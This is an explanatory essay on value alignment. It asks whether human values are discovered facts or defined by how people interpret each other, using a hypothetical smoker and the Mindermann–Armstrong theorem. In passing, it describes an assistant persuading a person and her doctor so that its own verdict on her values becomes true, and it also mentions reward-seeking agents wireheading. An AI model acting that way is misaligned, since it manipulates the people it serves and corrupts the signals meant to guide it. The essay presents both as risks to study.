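# Are human values a fact to be discovered, or are they defined by how people model each other?

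## What it would mean to define human values

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), "human values" are the things people care about for their own sake, such as health, friendship or honest treatment, that an AI system ought to respect or promote. Researchers in value alignment, the field that tries to build such systems, disagree about what kind of thing values are. Some think a person's values are a fact about that person, which a good enough investigator could discover. Others think a person has values only under some interpretation, and that the right interpretation is the one people already apply to each other.

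People often talk about "human values" but can say very little about what the phrase refers to. In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain write that they can talk and reason about human values but cannot define them or give a method for finding them. They might not be able to tell whether any of a set of candidate formulas captured human values, and they doubt that they would recognise a correct method if someone proposed one. Yet the phrase means something when they use it, and they ask what gives it that meaning.

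This kind of ignorance fits either view. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its composition, yet the word always referred to a definite substance. If "human values" works like "water", the missing definition is a gap in knowledge. *Learning values, or defining them?* offers a contrasting case in the 1986 World Cup match where Diego Maradona scored against England with his hand, the referee allowed the goal, and Argentina went through. Two people can know everything relevant about that match and still disagree over whether Argentina properly won, because one goes by the official result and the other by the rules. If "human values" works like "properly won", further investigation won't supply the definition, and somebody has to choose one.

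Most of the technical literature does not define human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The 82% figure partly reflects the sample, because the reviewers started from four well-known papers on training AI with human feedback and collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Deciding whether a paper defines values also takes judgement, and pairs of reviewers agreed about 75% of the time. Even if the count were somewhat different, most of the papers would still treat values as measurable without describing them.

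The phrase has other ambiguities. *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, a post from November 2025, complains that writers switch between what people prefer and what is morally good, and seldom say whether they mean one person, most people, or people as they would be after long reflection. One reply defended the vagueness on the grounds that newcomers love to argue about which values an AI should have, and a noncommittal term keeps attention on the engineering problem of pointing a mind at any target at all. That may be sensible when the subject is engineering, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the target is. The dispute over whether values are discovered or defined concerns the descriptive sense, what a person in fact cares about, and a cruel person has values in that sense as much as a kind one.

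### Nadia's cigarettes and the basic terms

Nadia, a hypothetical person, smokes every evening and regrets it each morning. She says she wants to stop. What does she value?

A *preference* ranks one option above another. At nine in the evening Nadia prefers a cigarette to no cigarette, and by morning she prefers the reverse. Her *values* are what she cares about for its own sake, rather than what she happens to choose or say on one occasion. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, observes that most AI systems in wide use assume that matching people's preferences will also match their values. A shopping assistant built on that assumption and guided by Nadia's evening choices would keep her supplied with cigarettes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that the usual formal tools, such as a ranking of options, have trouble separating enduring values from passing preferences.

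Three more terms come from the mathematics of decision-making. A *policy* is a complete description of what an agent does in each situation. Nadia's policy includes lighting the cigarette, and it also includes saying "I want to stop" and apologising to her lungs at breakfast. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, and researchers use it to represent what an agent is trying to achieve. (A *utility function* does much the same job for outcomes or whole histories.) A *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, with all the agent's skill and all its biases. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as

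p(R) = π

where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. An observer sees only π and has to work out both of the other two.

At least two pairs of R and p fit Nadia's behaviour. In one, R gives a high number to being a non-smoker, and p is a planner that gives in to cravings at night. In the other, R gives a high number to smoking and a smaller one to other people's approval, and p is an efficient planner that gets her both, using regretful remarks to win the approval. Both pairs predict that she will smoke and apologise for it. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that behaviour cannot determine which pair is right in cases like this, even with a rule favouring simple explanations. The observer therefore needs a *normative assumption*, meaning one about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

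A *reward signal* is a signal inside the brain that reinforces behaviour, and nicotine acts on such signals directly. It is different from a reward function, which is a description that somebody attributes to Nadia from outside.

*Value learning* is the project of having an AI infer human values from evidence instead of having people specify them by hand. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes its most demanding form, in which the AI learns from human behaviour an explicit utility function capturing what people care about, then pursues it more capably than people can. Imitating people would not be enough, since a perfect imitation of Nadia would smoke every evening. Behaviour is also limited evidence of values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) points out that different values can lead to the same behaviour, and de Font-Reaulx (2025) points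 out that people care about far more than their actions can ever show. For example, Nadia may care a good deal about what happens to her city a century from now without doing anything this year that reveals it.

### Three claims about a values object

Value learning in this form aims at a *values object*, a single representation of human values that a designer could separate from the rest of a mind and give to a machine. Believing that such an object exists involves three distinct claims.

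One is that some statements about what Nadia values are true and others are false. For instance, it seems plainly false that she smokes because she wants to damage her lungs.

Another is that the fact is unique, meaning that exactly one account of her values is correct. Trivial differences do not count against this. As Mindermann and Armstrong note, adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change how it ranks the options, just as switching from feet to metres does not change who is tallest. Uniqueness fails only if two equally good accounts disagree about something that matters, such as whether a friend who hides Nadia's cigarettes is doing what she wants.

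The last is that someone could write down her values separately from her beliefs, concepts and way of thinking. *The AI is the model* argues against this, though its author at first hoped it was possible. A person who wants to go to the gym wants to go to "the gym" as they understand it, not to produce a particular arrangement of atoms, so describing the desire also requires describing their picture of the world. An AI might in theory translate all of this into a utility function over every possible history of the universe, but the result would be too large to build or use. In a usable version, the AI has to keep referring to its model of the person, so values can't be separated from reasoning. People also have views about how an AI should interpret them, and those views bear on the AI's reasoning as well as its goals.

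The essay concedes that the object might exist in principle. *What is ambitious value learning?* is only about whether it exists in principle, since it assumes the AI has unlimited computing power and data. The two therefore conflict less than they appear to.

A person can accept that there is a fact about values and reject the other two claims, uniqueness and detachability. Senses of humour are similar. It is a fact that Nadia finds some jokes funny and others not, but nobody could separate her sense of humour from her memory and command of language and transfer it to someone else. The familiar objection that "humans have no utility function" is usually an objection to uniqueness or detachability, not to the existence of facts about values. Some designers have stopped looking for a detachable list of values when they shape an AI's own character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026)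 uses "good values" to mean care and ethical motivation combined with practical wisdom, rather than a fixed set of correct values.

### Found, fixed by interpretation, or several at once

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person taking this stance works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. The main answers to the question about Nadia differ on whether interpreting her this way only describes her values or helps make them what they are.

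One possibility is that human values are a fact to be discovered. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* gives this position a precise form. People treat the reward signals in their brains as evidence about what they value, as television viewers treat the pictures on the screen as evidence about an object in the film. A person's values are real exactly to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes many of those signals. The essay accepts that if no valuation does this, the sceptic is right. If one does, Nadia can be wrong about her own values, and so can everybody who knows her. The essay compares a drug rush to a television picture that turns half blue because of a fault in the set, which tells the viewer nothing about the film. By that reasoning, the pleasure Nadia gets from her evening cigarette is weak evidence that she values smoking. Her regret has no special authority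 either. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* observes that people sometimes look back on a goal and decide it was "more a social script than my own values", and Nadia might one day say this about giving up smoking.

The opposing answer is that people's models of each other determine what they value. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, holds that an agent having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world" but a stance somebody takes towards the agent. People instinctively take much the same stance towards one another, which is why it feels like observation. *Humans interpreting humans* says, for example, that nearly everyone agrees that a person who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. The post attributes this agreement to shared mental machinery,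 which people use to interpret themselves as well as others. This is *mutual modelling*, in which people model each other's wants and mistakes, including how others model them. The post then proposes the normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about them.

The assumption is only that such opinions are "informative", so someone who believes values can be discovered could accept it and treat the neighbours' opinions as fairly good evidence. The definitional view makes the stronger claim that once people have carefully applied their shared way of interpreting each other, there is no further fact for their conclusion to match. Nadia's sister, her doctor and Nadia herself would probably all say that she wants to be rid of cigarettes and gives in when she is tired. On this view, their agreement makes it true that she values stopping. A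 non-human observer might predict everything she does, yet describe her as a contented smoker with a habit of apologising. Armstrong would say that this observer lacks the human way of interpreting her, not that it is mistaken about the world.

An intermediate answer allows several acceptable interpretations and no best one. Ordinary ways of understanding people rule out most readings of Nadia, including the one about damaging her lungs, but they may leave two. Perhaps she values her health and has a weakness, or perhaps she values both her health and an hour of relief at the end of the day, so that neither her evening choice nor her morning regret reflects everything she values. Two friends could know all the facts about her and still disagree about which reading is right. A *meta-preference*, a preference about one's preferences, including how one wants to be interpreted, can narrow the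 range. *Goodhart: Endgame* argues that choosing a model of people should look like learning how they want others to model them. If Nadia wants her friends to treat the morning regret as the real her, that counts in favour of the first reading, though it counts for less if she says so only in the morning.

### What a designer would do differently

*Learning values, or defining them?* describes how people who build value-learning systems make this choice without noticing it. They typically write that humans have a true reward R and that their procedure P estimates it. Often nobody has shown that R exists, and P in effect defines human values as whatever it returns. When something goes wrong, a designer who believes in R will try to make P converge on it better, while one who knows that P is a definition will ask whether it is a good one.

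Suppose a household assistant relies on Nadia's sincere statements and concludes that she wants to quit. If her values are a fact behind those statements, the statements may be noisy evidence, and the assistant should look for better evidence, such as records of how she feels over months, her behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances, and perhaps direct measurements of her brain's reward signals. It could in principle come to know her values better than Nadia and all her friends do. If her values are instead defined by how people model each other, those data matter only through how people would interpret them. The assistant should then study how Nadia explains herself, how people close to her tell a lapse from a change of heart, and how she wants them to treat her at nine in the evening. A brain scan would not overrule people's settled interpretation, though it might give them a reason to revise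 it.

The definitional view also changes what counts as an error. An assistant looking for a discoverable fact can be wrong even if nobody ever notices. Under the definitional view, it is wrong if it interprets Nadia in a way no competent human would. Its designer can make a separate mistake by choosing a poor definition, as a football association would if its rules let a referee conceal a handball. When several interpretations are acceptable, the assistant errs by treating one as the only one, for example by throwing out Nadia's cigarettes because of what she said at breakfast.

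The definitional view risks letting an AI change the values it is supposed to serve. Skalse and Shovelain notice this risk in a scheme that would settle human values partly through surveys, which the AI could influence. Under a careless definition, an assistant could make its answer that smoking suits Nadia correct by persuading her, her sister and her doctor to believe it. If her values are a fact that does not depend on those opinions, the assistant would only have misled them.

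## The case that values are a fact about people

An assistant can mislead Nadia about her values only if there is something for her to be wrong about. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, have given the most detailed account of what that might be. They begin with ordinary remarks such as "I thought I wanted to be a barrister, but I tried it and it was dull." The speaker is admitting to a false belief about what they wanted, as well as reporting that one urge has replaced another.

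In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell distinguish learning from learning *about*. A rat that comes to press a lever for food has learned, because its behaviour has adapted, but it may have no picture of how the lever works. Wentworth and Lorell think people learn about their own values as a geologist learns about rocks, by holding a best guess and revising it as evidence comes in.

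How people talk about values isn't enough to show that values are a fact about them, because a confused person can have beliefs about something that doesn't exist, such as where their dog is when they don't own one. The account also has to explain where the evidence about values comes from and what it is evidence of.

### Reward as evidence

Evidence about values is harder to find than evidence about rocks, because a description of how the world is doesn't by itself tell anyone how it ought to be. Two people can agree on every fact about a dish while only one of them wants to eat it. In Wentworth and Lorell's account, the brain uses reward signals as evidence, raising its estimate of how much the person values something when that thing sets off a pleasant signal.

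Their example is a first plate of escamoles, a Mexican dish. The diner enjoys it and concludes that escamoles are good. Then somebody mentions that escamoles are ant larvae. The diner pictures them squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers their estimate of how good the dish is. Somebody else says that escamoles are very healthy. This produces no reward signal, but the diner already believes that they value health, so they raise the estimate again. Later the diner reflects that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which would have produced the same disgust whatever the diner valued. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about the diner's values, so the diner partly reverses the downgrade.

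Statisticians call that last step *explaining away*. A wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain to someone who has just seen a street-cleaning lorry go past. Wentworth and Lorell count explaining away as a prediction of their model, because if reward is evidence about values, learning the cause of a bad feeling should change what a person concludes from it. People do seem to reason this way about squeamishness, but a few familiar examples are far from a test.

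The model also explains why people don't usually try to seize control of their own reward signals, which AI researchers call wireheading. An agent that wants high reward has a strong reason to do this, but an agent that treats reward as evidence doesn't, because tampering would only make the evidence less reliable. Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had earlier proposed an idealised version of this design for AI, called "value reinforcement learning", mainly to avoid wireheading.

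### What the evidence is about

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* explains what these beliefs are about. Harry Potter doesn't exist. Only the ink, the film and the patterns in J. K. Rowling's brain do. Yet readers can know things about him, predict what he will do and discover something they had missed, and the books would be hard to summarise without the idea of him. Wentworth and Lorell think values are "fictional" in this sense. In their view, reward signals are physical events, and values are what those events consistently depict.

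We can call values fictional without conceding that people make them up by interpreting each other. What is true of Harry depends on the text, not on what readers believe, so an entire book club can misremember a scene.

One commenter under the essay described the idea in terms of description length, which suggests a way to write the test down. Let r be the full record of a person's reward signals and V a valuation, meaning a rule for how much the person values each thing. The cost of describing the record with the help of V is

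L(V) + L(r | V)

where L(V) is the length of the shortest statement of V, and L(r | V) is the length of whatever somebody who already knew V would still need in order to reconstruct the record. A person has values to the extent that some V makes this total much shorter than a description of the record without it.

The same test separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If two valuations and a switching date describe the record more briefly than any single valuation, the person's values changed. Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as examples, since the body's rewards differ consistently before and after. They contrast these with somebody who thinks they value power even if getting it hurts others somewhat, but feels unexpectedly squeamish when the time comes to hurt someone. If they would have felt squeamish at any earlier time too, one valuation fits the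 whole record, so their values stayed the same and they had been wrong about what they valued.

Another commenter asked what "real" could mean here, and the reply compared values to the temperature of a gas. In the standard model of a gas, the particles' velocities vary randomly around zero, and the temperature determines how widely they spread. Somebody who measured every particle could estimate the temperature very precisely but never perfectly, because slightly different temperatures could have produced the same velocities, and this toy world contains nothing else to measure. Scientists still use temperature because it predicts so much. If values are like this, even a complete record of Nadia's reward signals would leave some uncertainty about what she values. That uncertainty is tiny for a gas, but nobody knows how large it would be for a person. If it were large, the record would fit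 several quite different accounts of her values.

Wentworth and Lorell call the existence of a good V a "nontrivial empirical claim", and nobody has tested it. A test would need a long record of a person's reward signals and an agreed way to measure the length of a valuation, and neither exists. Experiments in which people's preferences shift with the wording of a question give some reason to doubt the claim, although they measure choices and answers rather than reward. So far, Wentworth and Lorell have stated clearly what would make values a fact, but they haven't shown that values are one.

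### Salt, upbringing and a drug somebody likes

Rats usually dislike very salty food, but a rat that is short of salt finds it rewarding. One commenter thought the account implied that the rat's values had flipped, when it seems more natural to say that the rat valued a healthy internal balance all along. The reply was that the account already supports the more natural reading. If "keep the body in balance" compresses the rewards from before and after the salt shortage better than two separate attitudes to salt, then the rat values balance.

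This is a good answer, but it can explain away too many apparent changes in values. We could describe the effect of pregnancy in the same way, as a single lifelong valuation with a clause about hormones. That description may be shorter or longer than two valuations and a switching date, depending on the language we write it in. If so, the difference between values that change and constant values that respond to circumstances is partly a choice of description. That difference would matter to an assistant deciding whether to honour what somebody wanted ten years ago.

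Another commenter worried about upbringing. A child whose friends admire hard work may come to feel good about dutiful effort, while the same child with parents who loved puzzles might have come to feel good about solving them. Adults who move to a new town may find after a few years that they have picked up its politics. Looking back, the commenter couldn't always tell whether to endorse such changes. Under Wentworth and Lorell's test, the values changed in these cases if the rewards changed for good. A description of somebody's values doesn't have to settle whether the change was welcome.

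The drug objection is more serious. Wentworth and Lorell say that a person who feels a drug rush will conclude that something is interfering with their rewards, but some people conclude that the drug is wonderful and want more. A commenter explained the difference by separating the thought of the drug from the thought of oneself pursuing it. If pursuing it feels bad to think about, perhaps for social reasons, the person describes the craving as an intrusion, and if it feels good, they describe it as something they want. The description can change easily. Someone made drowsy by an allergy pill may at first blame the pill, then forget about their plans and simply want to go to bed.

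The reply was that the model can accommodate this, because thoughts about oneself produce rewards of their own and the brain can estimate their value separately. That is true, but it leaves open which estimate counts when they conflict. Nadia finds her evening cigarette rewarding but not the thought of being a smoker. She can't dismiss a reward signal just because it has a physical cause, since they all do. Wentworth and Lorell's diner discounts disgust at insects as a built-in aversion, while new parents are supposed to accept the feelings that pregnancy brings as their own values. Perhaps a careful enough compression of the record would justify treating the two cases differently. If it doesn't, people are deciding which causes belong to them, and the account depends on self-interpretation after all.

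One commenter imagined a brain that loses all its reward signals and receives a control panel for programming new ones. The person would probably rebuild something like their old excitement and disgust, guided by what they remembered caring about, so the commenter concluded that values must be more than what the reward signals show. The reply was that reward signals are like a messaging service's database, and the person's memory of what they cared about is like a faster temporary copy. Engineers can restore a lost database from the copy, but in normal operation the database is still the authoritative record. This works as long as the copy almost always follows the database. Another commenter doubted that it does in reflective adults, who sometimes do very unrewarding things, such as going on hunger strike.

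### Values and goodness

People can't observe their own reward signals directly. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), Wentworth suggests a rough substitute, which is to imagine something and notice whether it brings on yearning, a feeling he calls "yumminess". His own examples include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of what goes on inside minds. He contrasts values in this sense with goodness, meaning whatever people tell each other they should value. Children learn goodness from parents, teachers and films. Some of it, like the rule against stealing, helps everyone, and some seems designed to make children easier to manage.

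In a society that condemns homosexuality, everyone around a gay man may believe that he doesn't really want men, and he may try hard to believe it too. He is still attracted to men, and now he is also ashamed of it. This example is probably the strongest intuitive case for the view that values are a fact, because it seems obvious that a whole community, and even the man himself, could be wrong about what he wants. Someone who defines values by how people model each other has to say that these people are interpreting him badly by standards they already accept.

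Steven Byrnes, a researcher, replied that the contrast leaves out norms people have made their own. A twelve-year-old may adore crop tops because the older girls she admires wear them. Her enthusiasm came from other people, but she would be insulted to hear that it wasn't hers. Wentworth agreed that a social message becomes part of a person's values once it triggers the feeling directly. If all she felt was a wish to be liked, she would value being liked rather than crop tops.

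This concession is consistent with values being a fact about a person. People learn their native language entirely from those around them, yet which language someone speaks is a fact about that person, and the neighbours can't change it by agreeing on a different answer. Similarly, other people can cause Nadia to have certain values without their opinions being what makes it true that she has them.

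One commenter raised a more awkward objection by comparing the gay man with a heroin addict. Both yearn for something that their society condemns, so the test of imagined yearning gives the same result for both. The commenter thinks they differ in what they want to want, because the addict is right to believe that he wants to be free of his craving, while the ashamed man is wrong to believe that he wants to be free of his attraction. Wentworth, answering somebody else, said that drugs such as heroin already let people overwrite their values. This is consistent with the earlier treatment of a drug rush as a fault in the signal, provided that one rush is a passing fault and a long addiction is a lasting change like pregnancy. But it oddly implies that if Nadia has smoked for long enough, nicotine may have made smoking one of her values, and her morning regret would be a wish to have different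 values.

Wentworth treats these ideas as unfinished. Two weeks later, in *the ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*, he describes "human values" as a placeholder for something he can't yet make fully clear, and calls Byrnes's arguments against his attempts "pretty compelling".

### Inferring one value from another

One commenter values helping sick friends but feels no yearning when imagining the drive to the supermarket for one of them. The obvious explanation is that people value the shopping for the friend's sake. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that such connections are common throughout human values and make them far more predictable than they seem.

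De Font-Reaulx takes values to be psychological facts. He defines a value as an outcome paired with a number representing how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. People can therefore value things they have never thought about. This creates what he calls the value generalization problem, in which an AI has to infer from someone's responses to a few outcomes how they would respond to all the others. Statistics can help with music, where millions of listeners have left records of their preferences, but no such records exist for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster.

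People infer preferences they have never observed all the time. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from the cousin's likely concern for health and an intact body.

His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. She values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu and believes that the vaccine helps. An observer who knows about her dislike of flu and her belief can predict that she will want the jab. An observer who sees her get the jab can reason in the other direction. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

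V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is whatever value o has in itself, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on that o affects. The impact on a single outcome x is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The first bracket is the expected value, counting only x, if o happens, and the second is the same quantity if o doesn't happen. The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. The first bracket is −5 and the second is −15, so the impact is 10. If she also minds the needle, so that r is −2, being vaccinated is worth 8 to her. If she believed she was immune, the two brackets would be equal, and being vaccinated would be worth −2 to her because of the needle.

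De Font-Reaulx presents this as a simplified version of the formula. Among other changes, a fuller version would use the effects of vaccinating Miriam rather than what we would infer from learning that she was vaccinated. These can differ because vaccinated people may, for instance, be frailer than average without the vaccine having caused their frailty.

De Font-Reaulx thinks that utility functions, a common way to represent preferences, hide this structure. A utility function can record that Miriam prefers being vaccinated, but not that she does so because of the flu. An AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring a reward function from behaviour, is likely to infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. It then couldn't predict what she would want if a better pill became available.

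De Font-Reaulx makes a persuasive case that values are orderly enough to learn about, but it supports the idea of a discoverable fact less than it first seems. His clearest evidence is that people predict each other's values well, and somebody who defines values through mutual modelling would expect that too. The formula also needs a starting stock of things that a person values for their own sake, and different stocks can lead to the same predictions. Miriam, for example, might get the jab to protect an elderly father rather than herself. And since the formula uses Miriam's own probabilities, her mistakes affect what she values. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for somebody who wants to smoke only because they falsely believe that it is nearly harmless.

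### Where the starting stock might come from

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that neither the total value V nor the built-in value r in the formula fully captures the values of humans and other animals. The brain may hold values in more than one form.

One speculative hypothesis, which combines neuroscience with machine learning, is that language plays a large part in forming values. According to this hypothesis, the cortex builds a model of the world by predicting what it will sense next, much as a language model learns from text. Concepts such as honesty and loyalty form in that model because people talk about them constantly. A more primitive system learns from basic rewards such as food and warmth. Once people are fed and warm, those rewards give them little guidance about what else to do, so they ask themselves what they should do and answer mostly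 from their culture. The cortex can also send its own signals to the reward system, so acting honestly may become rewarding in itself.

This would explain why people's values conflict, and why a conversation can change them. It would also explain why propaganda works by repetition, since a concept that keeps appearing beside things a person already likes becomes more likeable to them. Values would still be facts about brains, but they would not form a consistent system that a philosopher could extract, just as there is no exact formula for what counts as a chair. An AI could still learn them from human writing, much as children learn them from hearing people talk.

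If the hypothesis is right, it weakens Wentworth and Lorell's account, because reward would not be independent evidence about values. A belief about what one values could help produce the signals that seem to confirm it. However, older drives may matter more than the hypothesis implies. People who are warm and well fed still care intensely about status, and the values that dominate public talk may be the ones that spread most easily rather than the ones people live by.

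### Evolved intuitions

Human values could be a fact about how our species evolved, which doesn't depend on any one person's history. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines them as the adaptations that humans evolved, as social animals, for preferring some outcomes over others. They include selfish wants, such as having all the money in the town's banks, and the compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to somebody else.

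The definition picks out something that scientists can study, and it explains how people can go wrong. People evolved to love sugar and fat when both were scarce, and the same taste now gives them diabetes. But the definition settles less than a utility function would, because evolved intuitions only partly rank the possible outcomes. People feel strongly that nobody should kill all the humans, and they favour fairness, but they have almost no intuitions about the geography of Jupiter's moons. Many different utility functions fit these intuitions wherever those intuitions are clear. By the proposal's own account, much of evolutionary psychology also consists of plausible stories that nobody has tested.

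One critic objected that evolved values include ambition and dominance, which would be dangerous in an AI, and that they favour one's own tribe over the rest of humanity. The author answered that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share. But most people may well share the tribal instincts, in which case the definition would still include them.

Wentworth and Lorell reject this candidate for a different reason. When a commenter asked why they ignored evolution as the "author" of human values, the reply was that a finished book can differ from what its author intended, and that a person's values are the finished book. For example, evolution favoured sexual desire because it led to children, but a couple who use contraception may want the sex and not the children.

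The evolutionary definition also needs an account of how people can be mistaken about their values. Its author considers someone who loves sugar but doesn't want diabetes, and concludes that an AI would have to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought harder.

### What people would want after reflection

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, turned that idea into a proposal called *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would make this prediction for all of humanity and act on the desires on which people converged. Yudkowsky reportedly considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, but it remains the standard reference point.

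If a person's values are what they would want after reflection, those values may still be a fact about the person now, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Defining values this way also fits how people treat their own mistakes. If Nadia would give up smoking without regret once she had thought it through, that seems a good reason to say she really wants to quit. And since many moral disagreements rest on disagreements about the facts, people might agree more if they were better informed.

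The outcome of reflection, however, may depend on how the reflection goes, whereas a glass breaks in much the same way whoever drops it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Much of today's agreement may exist only because people have not reflected very far. Nearly everyone values health, for example, but health is useful for almost any purpose. Somebody who thinks only pleasure matters and somebody who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both support hospitals, but they will disagree about what to do once the hospitals are built. The example of Macron's cousin and the scorpion is open to the same doubt, because people with very different ultimate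 aims would all want the scorpion out of the bedroom.

Forethought also points out that somebody has to choose how the reflection works. People differ in how much weight they give to first intuitions relative to simple principles, which arguments persuade them, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views. If one way of reflecting is objectively correct, a person may reasonably ask why they should follow it instead of the way they prefer. If each person's preferred way is right for them, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusions. Even one person, such as Nadia, might reach different conclusions depending on whether she reads first about lung disease or about the value of small pleasures, without making a mistake in either case.

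Yudkowsky's proposal partly answers this, because it acts only on desires that converge. If Nadia ends up wanting to quit on nearly every path, an assistant can rely on that desire and not act on the ones that differ between paths. This standard is much lower than Forethought's, which requires people to agree closely enough to want the same nearly ideal future. The evolutionary proposal suggests extrapolating only a limited distance, which would keep the paths closer together. But the result then depends on the limit, and Nadia's present desires don't determine where to set it.

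People may also refuse to accept the result. Forethought imagines someone who is choosing a birthday present for their partner and suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would see no justification for putting their partner ahead of strangers. Most people would buy the present anyway. If the reflective version of the buyer would have given the money to strangers, it is hard to see why that version should determine what the buyer values.

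## Why behaviour alone cannot fix a person's values

An AI assistant can't wait for Nadia to finish reflecting, and it has no record of her reward signals, but it can watch what she does. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, and computer scientists do the same with inverse reinforcement learning. But Mindermann and Armstrong's 2018 theorem shows that neither method works unless the observer assumes something about how well the person pursues what they want.

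### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person's life as a series of states, such as "nine in the evening, tired, cigarettes in the drawer". In each state the person takes one of a finite number of actions, which affects the next state. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A policy π describes the person's behaviour by assigning a single action to each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and the pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

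The observer in this set-up knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so they would learn nothing from further observation. They only have to split π into p and R.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

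Suppose Nadia chooses each evening whether to smoke or abstain, and always smokes. One explanation is that her reward function gives smoking 1 and abstaining −1, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward. On this account, she is a rational smoker. Another is that her reward function gives smoking −1 and abstaining 1, but her planner picks the action with the lowest reward. On this account, she wants to abstain but always does what she wants least. Both accounts predict that she smokes every evening, real or hypothetical, so her behaviour cannot show which is right. But an assistant acting on her values would help her smoke under the first account and abstain under the second.

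We reject the account of Nadia as self-defeating because we already believe that people tend to pursue what they want, and we can't infer that belief from π.

Mindermann and Armstrong go on to build three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy and tell the observer nothing useful about the person.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Indifferent: returns π for every reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and smokes anyway |
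| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything except what she does |

The trick behind the last pair works on any account of any person's behaviour. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that responds to any reward function R as p would respond to −R, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So for every account of Nadia, there is another that fits her behaviour equally well but reverses everything she wants.

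Asking her what she wants doesn't solve this, because her policy includes what she says. On the greedy account, saying "I want to stop" is just another thing she wants to do. When a commenter suggested using people's statements about themselves as evidence, Armstrong answered that a statement is an act like any other, and that the observer needs some way of knowing whether it is true.

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some ambiguity. Somebody who sees Nadia only at home can't learn how she would weigh a cigarette against missing a train. If she were perfectly rational, watching her in more environments could reduce that ambiguity. The ambiguity in the theorem is worse, because π already covers every situation and the observer still can't split it.

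### What the ambiguity can cost

The cost of acting on the wrong reward function is its *regret*, meaning the reward that the best possible policy would have collected minus the reward that the chosen policy did collect:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here V*(R) is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve under R, and V(π, R) is the expected reward of π under R. In this formula, π is the assistant's policy, not Nadia's.

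Suppose the assistant decides tonight whether Nadia smokes, and doesn't know whether she is the rational smoker or the self-defeating non-smoker. If it always supplies the cigarette and she is the non-smoker, it collects −1 where it could have collected 1, for a regret of 2. If it always withholds the cigarette and she is the smoker, the regret is also 2. No choice could do worse than that. If it tosses a coin, it collects 0 on average whoever she is, for a regret of 1. Changing the odds doesn't help. An assistant that supplies the cigarette with probability q has a regret of 2q if she is the non-smoker and 2(1 − q) if she is the smoker, and one of these is always at least 1. (The coin toss is a simplification, because Mindermann and Armstrong consider only policies that don't involve chance.)

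The general result is that for any policy π, some reward function R gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

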